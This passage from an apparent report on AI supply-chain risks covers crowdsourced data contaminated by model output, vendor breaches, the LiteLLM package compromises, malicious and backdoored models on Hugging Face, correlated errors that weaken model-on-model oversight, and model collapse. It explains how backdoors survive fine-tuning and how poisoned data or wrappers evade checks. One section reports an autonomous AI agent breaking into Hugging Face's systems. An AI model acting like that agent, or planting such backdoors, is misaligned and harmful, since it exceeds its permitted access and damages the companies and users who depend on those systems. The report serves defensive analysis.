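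A more ordinary problem is that a developer pays for human work and receives a model's output. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers recorded keystrokes, which reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by a model. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

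*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues, estimated that the rate of model use was about 30 percent when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and adding obstacles such as disabling copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The summaries written with models were good but resembled one another, and workers who had been asked not to use a model left out more of the essential information. A buyer who checked only whether each summary was accurate would therefore favour the workers who had used a model.

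A later survey suggests that the habit has persisted. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34 percent of participants on Prolific, another platform for online studies, admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The figure is self-reported, so the true rate could be higher.

None of these studies measured expert vendors, whose workers earn far more and may lose well-paid work if caught. Mercor, for example, advertised a job for Chinese-qualified lawyers at 70 to 80 dollars an hour. But Inc. magazine reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that Scale AI, a large vendor, had struggled with contributors to a Google project who submitted nonsense or text from ChatGPT. The damage may also be worse in expert work, because developers often buy tasks that current models fail, and a worker who gives such a task to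 a model is likely to submit a wrong answer.

Sometimes the vendor itself uses a model to produce the data. 虎嗅网 cites Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, as saying that apart from a few leading companies, most small data start-ups sell almost entirely synthetic data that gets a brief human check at most. Other vendors reportedly use large numbers of accounts to query the best foreign models, then collect the models' written reasoning and sell it as premium data. These claims are insiders' impressions, not measurements. A developer that bought such data would unknowingly be training its model on the output of another, undisclosed model.

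### What quality checks catch

Vendors and buyers check the work by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, giving the same item to several workers and comparing the results, and having senior workers review tasks. Some vendors also record screenshots to verify working hours. Buyers can train a small model with and without a supplier's data to see whether the data helps, a test called an ablation. 虎嗅网 reports that large Chinese developers now run ablations on each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers that do poorly.

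Careless work tends to fail these checks because it is frequent and its errors are unsystematic. Suppose a buyer inspects a random share s of the items, and a reviewer who sees a bad item recognises it with probability d. With k bad items in the order, the chance of missing all of them is approximately

P(miss) = (1 − s × d)^k

In the Chinese order, where scripts allegedly produced 95,000 of the 100,000 items, a buyer who checked a random sample would almost certainly have found at least one bad item, even if reviewers recognised only one in a hundred of those they saw. With 100 poisoned items and a 5 percent sample, the result depends on how well the attacker has disguised them. The buyer misses all 100 only 8 percent of the time if reviewers recognise half of those they see, but 95 percent of the time if they recognise one in a hundred. Wan and colleagues also tested poison in which every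 answer was correct, so a reviewer who checked only for correctness would have had no reason to reject it.

Comparing workers' answers assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Workers who follow the same plan agree with one another, and a high rate of agreement normally counts as a sign of quality. If three randomly chosen workers judge each item and the majority decides, a group that makes up a share q of the workforce controls

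3q² − 2q³

of the items. For q = 1 percent, that is only 0.03 percent, or 30 items in an order of 100,000. For q = 10 percent, it is 2.8 percent. To reach the 5 percent that Rando and Tramèr needed, the group would have to make up about 13.5 percent of the workforce. Voting is therefore a good defence against a single bad worker, as long as the vendor really assigns items at random. It gives much less protection when one subcontractor supplies most of the workers, or when the corrupt person is the manager who assembles the final files. Long expert tasks are also expensive to duplicate, so a single writer and a single reviewer may be all that the developer pays for.

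Workers who use the same model would also share its errors, even without coordinating. Known-answer questions may not expose these workers. Westwood's 2025 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* describes an AI system that answers online surveys and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. A screenshot would show a chatbot in another window but not one on the worker's phone.

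Ablations measure average performance, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged, as one did in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues. A malicious supplier might even do well in an ablation if the rest of its work was excellent.

### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026 hackers reached Mercor through malicious code that other attackers had planted in LiteLLM, a free software package that connects programs to AI services. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It didn't answer questions about the hackers' claims. Mint reports that a Mercor spokesperson would not say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

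The larger claims come from Lapsus$, a group that steals data and demands payment for it. On 30 March it said it had taken four terabytes from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page for possible claimants by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that divides the allegedly stolen data into about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data, 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and 3 terabytes of video and identity documents. The complaint takes these numbers from public reporting, so they do not independently confirm the hackers' claims.

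Customers were most worried that their training methods had been exposed. A vendor's project files can show which skills a laboratory is trying to improve, how it selects data and what it counts as a good answer. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, writes that the stolen material was allegedly on sale for a million dollars without exclusive rights, less than Mercor then paid its contractors in a day. He also notes that outsiders did not know how much annotated data or process information it contained. The published accounts describe copying and do not mention changes to training data, though an intruder with permission to change files could also have altered the data.

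Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as a Meta spokesman later confirmed. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that one lawsuit, filed on 1 April, alleges the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 22 April there were at least seven class actions, according to Bindley's *USA* (2026), first published by the Wall Street Journal.

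Some of the lawsuits concern more than the breach. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor gave clients data it had collected by monitoring contractors' computers, and that it trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. If the second allegation is true, a developer could face claims over documents that a contractor brought from a previous job. Mercor told Bindley that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

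Mercor kept growing after the breach. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach, but investors were discussing a deal that would value the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Mercor had not confirmed the deal by 10 September.

### Vendors with divided loyalties

A supplier can also become a risk when its owner or its other customers compete with the buyer. In June 2025 Meta paid about 14.3 billion dollars for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with Scale. Google had intended to spend about 200 million dollars with Scale that year. OpenAI also confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale,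 though it had started before the deal. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect customers' data. In July it cut 200 jobs, about 14 percent of its staff.

These customers left because of what Meta might learn about their plans, although nobody had shown that Scale had passed on secrets or that its data had got worse. Their departure shows that large buyers can change suppliers fairly quickly, which limits their dependence on any one vendor. But the replacement vendors also serve several competing laboratories, and Meta itself was buying from Mercor until the breach.

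In late 2026, Forbes reported that American vendors including Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing were selling to Chinese companies, and cited industry estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spent about 500 million dollars a year with such vendors. Some of these sales are of ready-made datasets, which a vendor can sell repeatedly. Micro1's gross margin on such products is 80 to 90 percent, according to Inc. Russia, so vendors have a strong reason to resell them. A flaw in a resold dataset could reach several competing models.

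ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies selling to Chinese laboratories. It found data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments for software engineering. It also reports that Chinese buyers have asked for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because these had already proved useful.

The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor over these sales. In December, Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported the response of Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. He confirmed that the company had Chinese customers, said they brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, and rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 has a commercial interest in the dispute because it competes with Mercor and advertises that it does not sell to Chinese developers.

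Forbes had earlier put China's share of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 2 percent. Both figures could be right if they cover different periods. Either way, the sums are small. Two percent of Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year would be about 12 million dollars, so most of the estimated 500 million must go to other vendors. But the share might rise. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cited two people who said Mercor planned to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

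Neither Foody's denial nor the public evidence settles whether Mercor sold Chinese buyers the same tasks it had made for American laboratories or new ones made with the same experience. American laboratories can buy exclusive rights, for up to four or five times the normal price according to ChinaTalk. These rights stop a vendor from reselling the same environment, but the vendor can still use what it learned from one customer's mistakes to build a similar environment for a competitor.

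## Models and software taken from others, and how one fault reaches many systems

Few teams that build on language models train one from scratch. Most download a finished model, often adapt it with a public dataset, and run it with free software packages. They usually get models and datasets from Hugging Face, and Python packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Thousands of other teams may be using the same files.

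### What comes with a download

A model on a hub is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually contains settings, a file that defines how text is split into tokens, and a template that puts a conversation into the format the model needs. Some models also include Python code, and some datasets come with a script that loads them. Anyone who downloads these files takes on any faults in them, as well as any effects the original training data had on the weights.

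Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a fault in the weights, because it starts from those weights and usually changes them only a little. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted a backdoor in a small language model, then fine-tuned it on clean data as a user would. When the attacker had access to the user's fine-tuning data, the trigger changed how the model classified film reviews in nearly every test. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports an earlier case with an image model, a backdoored network that recognised American traffic signs. After the network was retrained on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

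An adapter can carry the same kind of fault into a sound model, and so can a merge, which combines the weights of several models into a new one. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* notes that merged models are very popular on Hugging Face and have topped one of its leaderboards. A service that only converts files to another format is also a supplier. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could have hijacked a Hugging Face conversion service and used its identity to propose changes to other people's models.

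Users have little evidence of where a model came from. Most models have a model card, which is documentation that the uploader writes, but OWASP points out that the card doesn't guarantee the model's origin. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited the weights of an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

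### Malicious code and malicious weights

A malicious model file can attack the computer that loads it, even if the model is never run. Many PyTorch models are saved in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Loading the file carries out those instructions, which can include any command the user's account is allowed to run. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a short description of them, so loading it runs no code. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model, because the backdoor is stored in those same numbers.

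Hugging Face checks uploads with an antivirus program and lists the functions that each pickle file would call. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, run further scans there. These tools look for code or for suspicious operations in a model's structure, so they miss behaviour that the model learned in training. OWASP says that static inspection of a model offers little assurance. Methods that search the weights for backdoors are separate and less mature.

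| Fault | Where it is | When it takes effect | What a file scanner can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Pickle files, a model's own Python code, dataset scripts | When someone loads the file | Known malware and calls to dangerous functions |
| Backdoor or planted belief | Weights or adapter | When the model answers | Nothing, if the behaviour was learned |
| Poisoned examples | Dataset | After someone trains on them | Nothing, since the file is ordinary text |
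| Altered prompts or answers | Templates, settings and the code around the model | When the model answers | Suspicious code, if the scanner reads these files |

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. The system found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and 9 malicious dataset scripts. JFrog reported a similar total in February 2024, around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them gave a remote server control of the machine that loaded it.

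Protect AI and Hugging Face published a much larger number in April 2025. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models from 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, 3.7 percent of the repositories had a flagged model, nearly 300 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Most of the gap comes from the definitions, because a file can be "unsafe or suspicious" but harmless if it calls a function that an attacker might also use. Zhao and colleagues' figure is the better guide to how many uploads are attacks, although it omits any that the detectors missed.

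In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code the site's pickle scanner had missed. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, so the scanner could not read them properly. Hugging Face removed the models after the report.

The programs that load and run models have the same weaknesses. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model components. Unsafe loading of untrusted data and command injection each appeared 22 times, and code injection appeared 24 times. One of the unsafe-loading advisories concerned vLLM, a popular program for running models. In a sample of 100 advisories, the researchers classed 44 as supply-chain risks. These figures count reports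 of exploitable flaws, not attacks. The researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models, which suggests that ordinary security practice would prevent many of these flaws.

### Changing the answers without changing the model

An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the files around it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied the wrapper code that prepares a user's prompt and formats the model's answer, and the settings file that this code reads. In their scenario, someone copies a sound model, alters both files and uploads the bundle to a hub. The wrapper changes the answers only if its text and the settings file match in a particular way. A reviewer would not find a readable trigger in either file alone.

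The weights are identical to the official ones, so checking them would not reveal the wrapper. This isn't training-data poisoning, and retraining would not fix it. The team demonstrated the method on fifteen language and vision-language systems. Testing that many systems adds less evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished its answer and hardly depends on which model wrote it.

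The attack also has a practical weakness, because the wrapper needs a secret key when it runs and the published files do not contain it. Arif and colleagues assume that whoever wants to activate the behaviour supplies the key through the system's configuration. A stranger who only uploads a bundle would normally have no way to do that on a victim's computer. A simpler wrapper would not need the key, but a reviewer could recognise it more easily. Developers should therefore check the wrapper and settings of a downloaded model as carefully as the weights.

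### The two LiteLLM compromises

In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM, the package through which hackers reached Mercor. Programs that use LiteLLM tend to hold valuable passwords and keys.

The March attack began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system installed. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP published a corrupted version of Trivy on 19 March and used it to steal the tokens that let LiteLLM's maintainers publish releases. On 24 March the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code was absent from the project's public source code, so reading that source would not have revealed it.

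According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the LiteLLM exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes and led to over 119,000 downloads. The day after the attack, Willison (2026) had linked to a lower count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the index and published them later. They work out at about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700 installations a minute, so nearly half of installations must have fetched whatever version was newest.

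The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and it could install a program that kept fetching further instructions. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material, which held 433,909 files. The firm traced about 119,000 of them to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organisations in a separate copy but stressed that an exposed organisation has not necessarily been breached.

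LiteLLM's developers improved their security after March, partly by adopting Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. The system did not stop the October attackers, who took over the release process.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces that attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an internal tool in a public repository. Colleagues soon removed the key and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the tool and steal a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave the attacker control of every repository, and the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens through further thefts.

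A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used a different stolen identity for each step. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

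LiteLLM said that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature showed only that the release came from that pipeline. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Ready-to-run copies stayed on Docker, a service for distributing packaged software, until 14:20. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

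| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Publishing tokens stolen through a corrupted version of Trivy | A key exposed in May and never cancelled, then stolen GitHub tokens |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| What the malware took | Cloud credentials, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets | Cloud credentials, login keys, browser passwords, access files for AI coding tools |

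The October download figure comes from the security company Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). It equals about 470 downloads a minute, when LiteLLM had around 23 million downloads a week, or 2,280 a minute. On these numbers, only about a fifth of installations fetched the newest version, compared with nearly half in March. Users may have become more cautious, but the two counts come from different organisations and may not be comparable.

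Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. Wiz said this matched a known type of crime in which thieves run AI services at the account owner's expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Both attacks stole credentials, and neither is known to have altered anyone's training data, though that is partly because nobody has reported checking. A stolen cloud key may let its holder edit stored files as well as read them, and both pieces of malware could download more programs. A developer whose training machines installed either release would need to compare its datasets with earlier copies to find any changes.

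PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. This simple precaution would have protected users from both attacks on LiteLLM, because PyPI blocked each malicious version within three hours. However, a cooldown also delays security fixes unless someone exempts them, and it doesn't stop malicious code that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period.

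### The breach of Hugging Face

An attack on the hub itself could be more serious, because an intruder who could replace files would reach everyone who downloaded them afterwards. In July 2026 an AI agent system, which OpenAI later said was probably its own, broke into part of Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system to run code on one of its machines, and that the intruder then spread to several internal clusters.

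Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host there. The company checked its own published packages and found them clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that finding no altered package doesn't prove the intruder lacked permission to alter one. An independent check would need fingerprints of the hosted files, made before July and stored elsewhere. Users who kept such fingerprints can check their downloads, but most people downloading a model for the first time have nothing to compare it with.

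### One bad source and twenty systems

A shared supplier changes how failures are distributed, even if it is no worse than any other. Suppose 20 systems each have a 1 percent chance of relying on a bad source. If each has its own source, and the sources fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.182

or about 18 percent. If all 20 use the same source, the chance is only 1 percent, but then every system fails together.

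| | 20 separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one system fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10^40 | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in the two arrangements, but most people would not be indifferent between them, because 20 simultaneous failures usually do more than 20 times the harm of one. If one hospital's software fails, its patients can go elsewhere, but they can't if every hospital nearby has the same fault.

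In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulated this kind of escalation among 220 imaginary banks that bought AI services from 60 vendors. The most important vendors scored about 3.1 times as high for criticality as those in the middle tier, but a compromise at one of them caused about 8.3 times the average loss. Leytes warns against treating any of these numbers as a forecast. The simulation also assumed concentration by assigning 194 of the 220 banks to the busiest vendor, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how concentrated real banks' suppliers are.

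### How much real systems share

Real AI systems fall between the two columns of the table. The most direct evidence comes from family trees of models, which link each fine-tuned model to the one it started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling families that varied widely in size and shape. Models in the same family resembled one another in their recorded traits, such as languages and licences. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which means downstream developers were making similar changes.

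Some of those changes make faults harder to trace. Model cards became shorter from parent to child and used more templates and automatically generated text. Licences often became more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. The trees also leave out any parent model that the uploader did not declare.

A family tree shows which systems could have inherited a fault, but testing is needed to find out which ones did. Fine-tuning removed almost all of the planted preferences in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, whereas the backdoors planted by Kurita and colleagues survived it. Family trees also miss cases where one model is trained on text generated by another, which can pass on traits too. For example, Olmo 3 has no parent in such a tree, although Alibaba's models generated some of its training data.

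Other researchers look for shared faults in the models' answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a test with four options, models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

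These correlations do not prove that the models share a bad source. A misleading question can lead two unrelated models to the same wrong answer, and if the official answer is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one. Accurate models get most ordinary questions right, so defective questions may account for a larger share of their remaining errors. Still, anyone who uses several models as a safeguard needs to know how often they fail together, whatever the cause.

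Shared errors matter most where one model checks another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for ability. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. A developer who uses one model to filter another's output may therefore catch fewer errors than the two models' separate accuracy figures suggest.

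### Recalling a dataset after training

When a supplier discovers a fault, it can withdraw the file but not the models that other people have already built with it. A clear example is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images that was used to train image generators. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspect entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

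LAION withdrew the dataset, along with the smaller LAION-400M. By then developers had trained several versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, on parts of LAION-5B, and anyone could download the weights. Withdrawing the dataset did not change those weights or the many models fine-tuned from them. Thiel recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safety measures. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face only in August 2024, and other people's copies stayed online.

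That same month LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. Developers can train new models on it, but it does not change models already trained on the old list. Software is easier to recall, since someone who installed the malicious version of LiteLLM could delete it and change every password.

### When sharing is safer

LAION-5B also shows the benefit of a common source. Thiel could search it because LAION had published the list, and one search helped everyone who used the dataset. If 20 developers had each collected their own images in private, outsiders could not have checked the collections, and some would probably have contained the same material. Few small developers could pay for an equally thorough search.

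Widely used software also has more users who might notice a problem. During the March attack, PyPI received 13 reports from LiteLLM's users, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. A malicious version of an obscure package might have stayed up for months, though it would have reached far fewer people.

How much safer a common source must be depends on how one weighs simultaneous failures. In the example of 20 systems, any reduction below 1 percent is enough to make the shared source better on average. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number of systems that fail together. The expected harm from separate sources is then

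20 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.2² = 0.238

and the expected harm from a shared source with failure probability p is 400p. The two are equal when p is about 0.06 percent, so the common source has to be some 17 times safer than each of the separate ones. A popular dataset with paid reviewers might manage that against 20 hurried private collections. Popularity alone gives no such assurance, since LAION-5B had been public for 21 months before Thiel's report.

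## How training on model-written text degrades a model

Text written by one model can damage the next model trained on it, even without an attacker or an obvious mistake. Every model copies its training text imperfectly, and the errors can build up if a developer trains a second model on the first one's output and a third on the second one's. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse", though they disagree about exactly what counts.

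*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses heights instead of text. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. A statistician measures n people, fits a bell curve to their heights and discards the measurements. She then draws n imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each fitted curve represents a model, and each set of imaginary heights represents synthetic data.

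The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean:

s² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The measurements lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too low on average:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

The next round starts from this lower variance and loses the same fraction again. After t rounds the expected variance is

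(1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With n = 100 and t = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. In most runs the variance still shrinks towards zero, because a 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves only 99 percent. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. For n = 100, the average variance after 100 rounds is still 100 percent of the original, but the median is only about 36 percent. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, the average is about 37 percent and the median about 13 percent.

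*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns against relying only on average error, because a developer trains just one sequence of models, and that sequence will very probably lose variety even if the average over all possible sequences looks acceptable. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with the unbiased estimates, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The expected distance from the original curve still grows without limit, partly because the fitted mean drifts a little further each round.

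However, sampling error alone causes collapse slowly. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. By the formula above, the expected variance halves in 69 rounds when n is 100 and in about 693,000 rounds when n is a million. Commercial training sets are far larger than that, and there have been only a handful of model generations.

Real models also make other errors. Shumailov and colleagues list two that would remain even with unlimited data: the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may favour some wrong answers over others. These errors could make collapse much faster than in the bell curve example.

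### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model only counts how often each word appears in a text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at those rates. A word that appeared once in the original will appear once in the copy on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained on the copy, gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return.

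Suresh and colleagues' results give the chance that a rare word survives k rounds. If it appeared λ times in the original text, the chance is approximately

1 − exp(−λ × g_k)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Appearances in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
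| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A word's expected lifetime is roughly proportional to its original count and hardly depends on the total length of the text. With a million observations per round, ten rounds would reduce the bell curve's expected variance by only about 0.001 percent. In a text of a million words, ten rounds would remove 84 percent of the words that had appeared only once. Losing them would barely change the score on a test of average performance, since each made up a millionth of the text.

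Language models can give some probability to a sentence they have never seen, so a phrase lost from the training data may reappear. But developers often generate text with settings that favour the most likely words, such as a low temperature, which makes the model's choices less random. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that these settings remove rare material from the generated text, so that material is missing from the next training set. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare cases are often the ones relevant to marginalised groups.

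### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in a language model by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the fine-tuned model the collection in blocks of 64 tokens, and it generated the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations made a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which the team used to fine-tune the next generation of the model. They ran each experiment five times.

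The paper measures each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. For later generations trained for five passes on only synthetic data, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Measured against the score of 34, this probably means a rise of 20 to 28 points. These models predicted Wikipedia text clearly worse than the one trained on real articles, but still much better than the original OPT-125m.

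In a second version, with ten passes, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and the damage was minor.

The samples of text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Text generators often repeat themselves like this, so the team also ran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. The penalty made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

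Most of the later models' text shifted towards phrases that the first model was very likely to produce, but the later models also produced more sentences that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues interpret these unlikely sentences as mistakes inherited from earlier generations.

Two features of the experiment make its result hard to apply to commercial training. First, the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. This discards unusual text at every round, whereas the mathematical theory assumes random sampling, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage sampling error caused on its own. Second, the prompts always came from the original articles, so even the generations trained without original data kept some connection to human writing. The models might have deteriorated faster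 if the prompts had also been model-written.

The theory also assumes that each model learns only from its immediate predecessor's output. A misprint in the published paper obscured this assumption. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the one affected line of notation in an *Author Correction*, which left the results unchanged.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

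Developers normally keep their old text when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each round with adding to it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one arm, the next model trained only on the new collection, and in the other it trained on all the collections so far, including the first.

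The models' error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when new data replaced old, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. This held for every model size and both temperatures tested, though with replacement the error rose faster at the lower temperature.

Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, which could explain their better scores. To check this, the team tested entirely synthetic training sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

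These results are limited because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether small models could preserve simple machine-written prose. Human writing contains many more rare cases that a model could lose. Accumulation also worked less well with images. A model trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse even when the photographs stayed in the training set, and it stopped generating details such as glasses.

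### The bound for linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number y from d inputs x. The true relation is

y = x · w* + noise

where w* holds the correct weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model learns from T real examples. Each later round keeps the same inputs but replaces the real answers with the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise.

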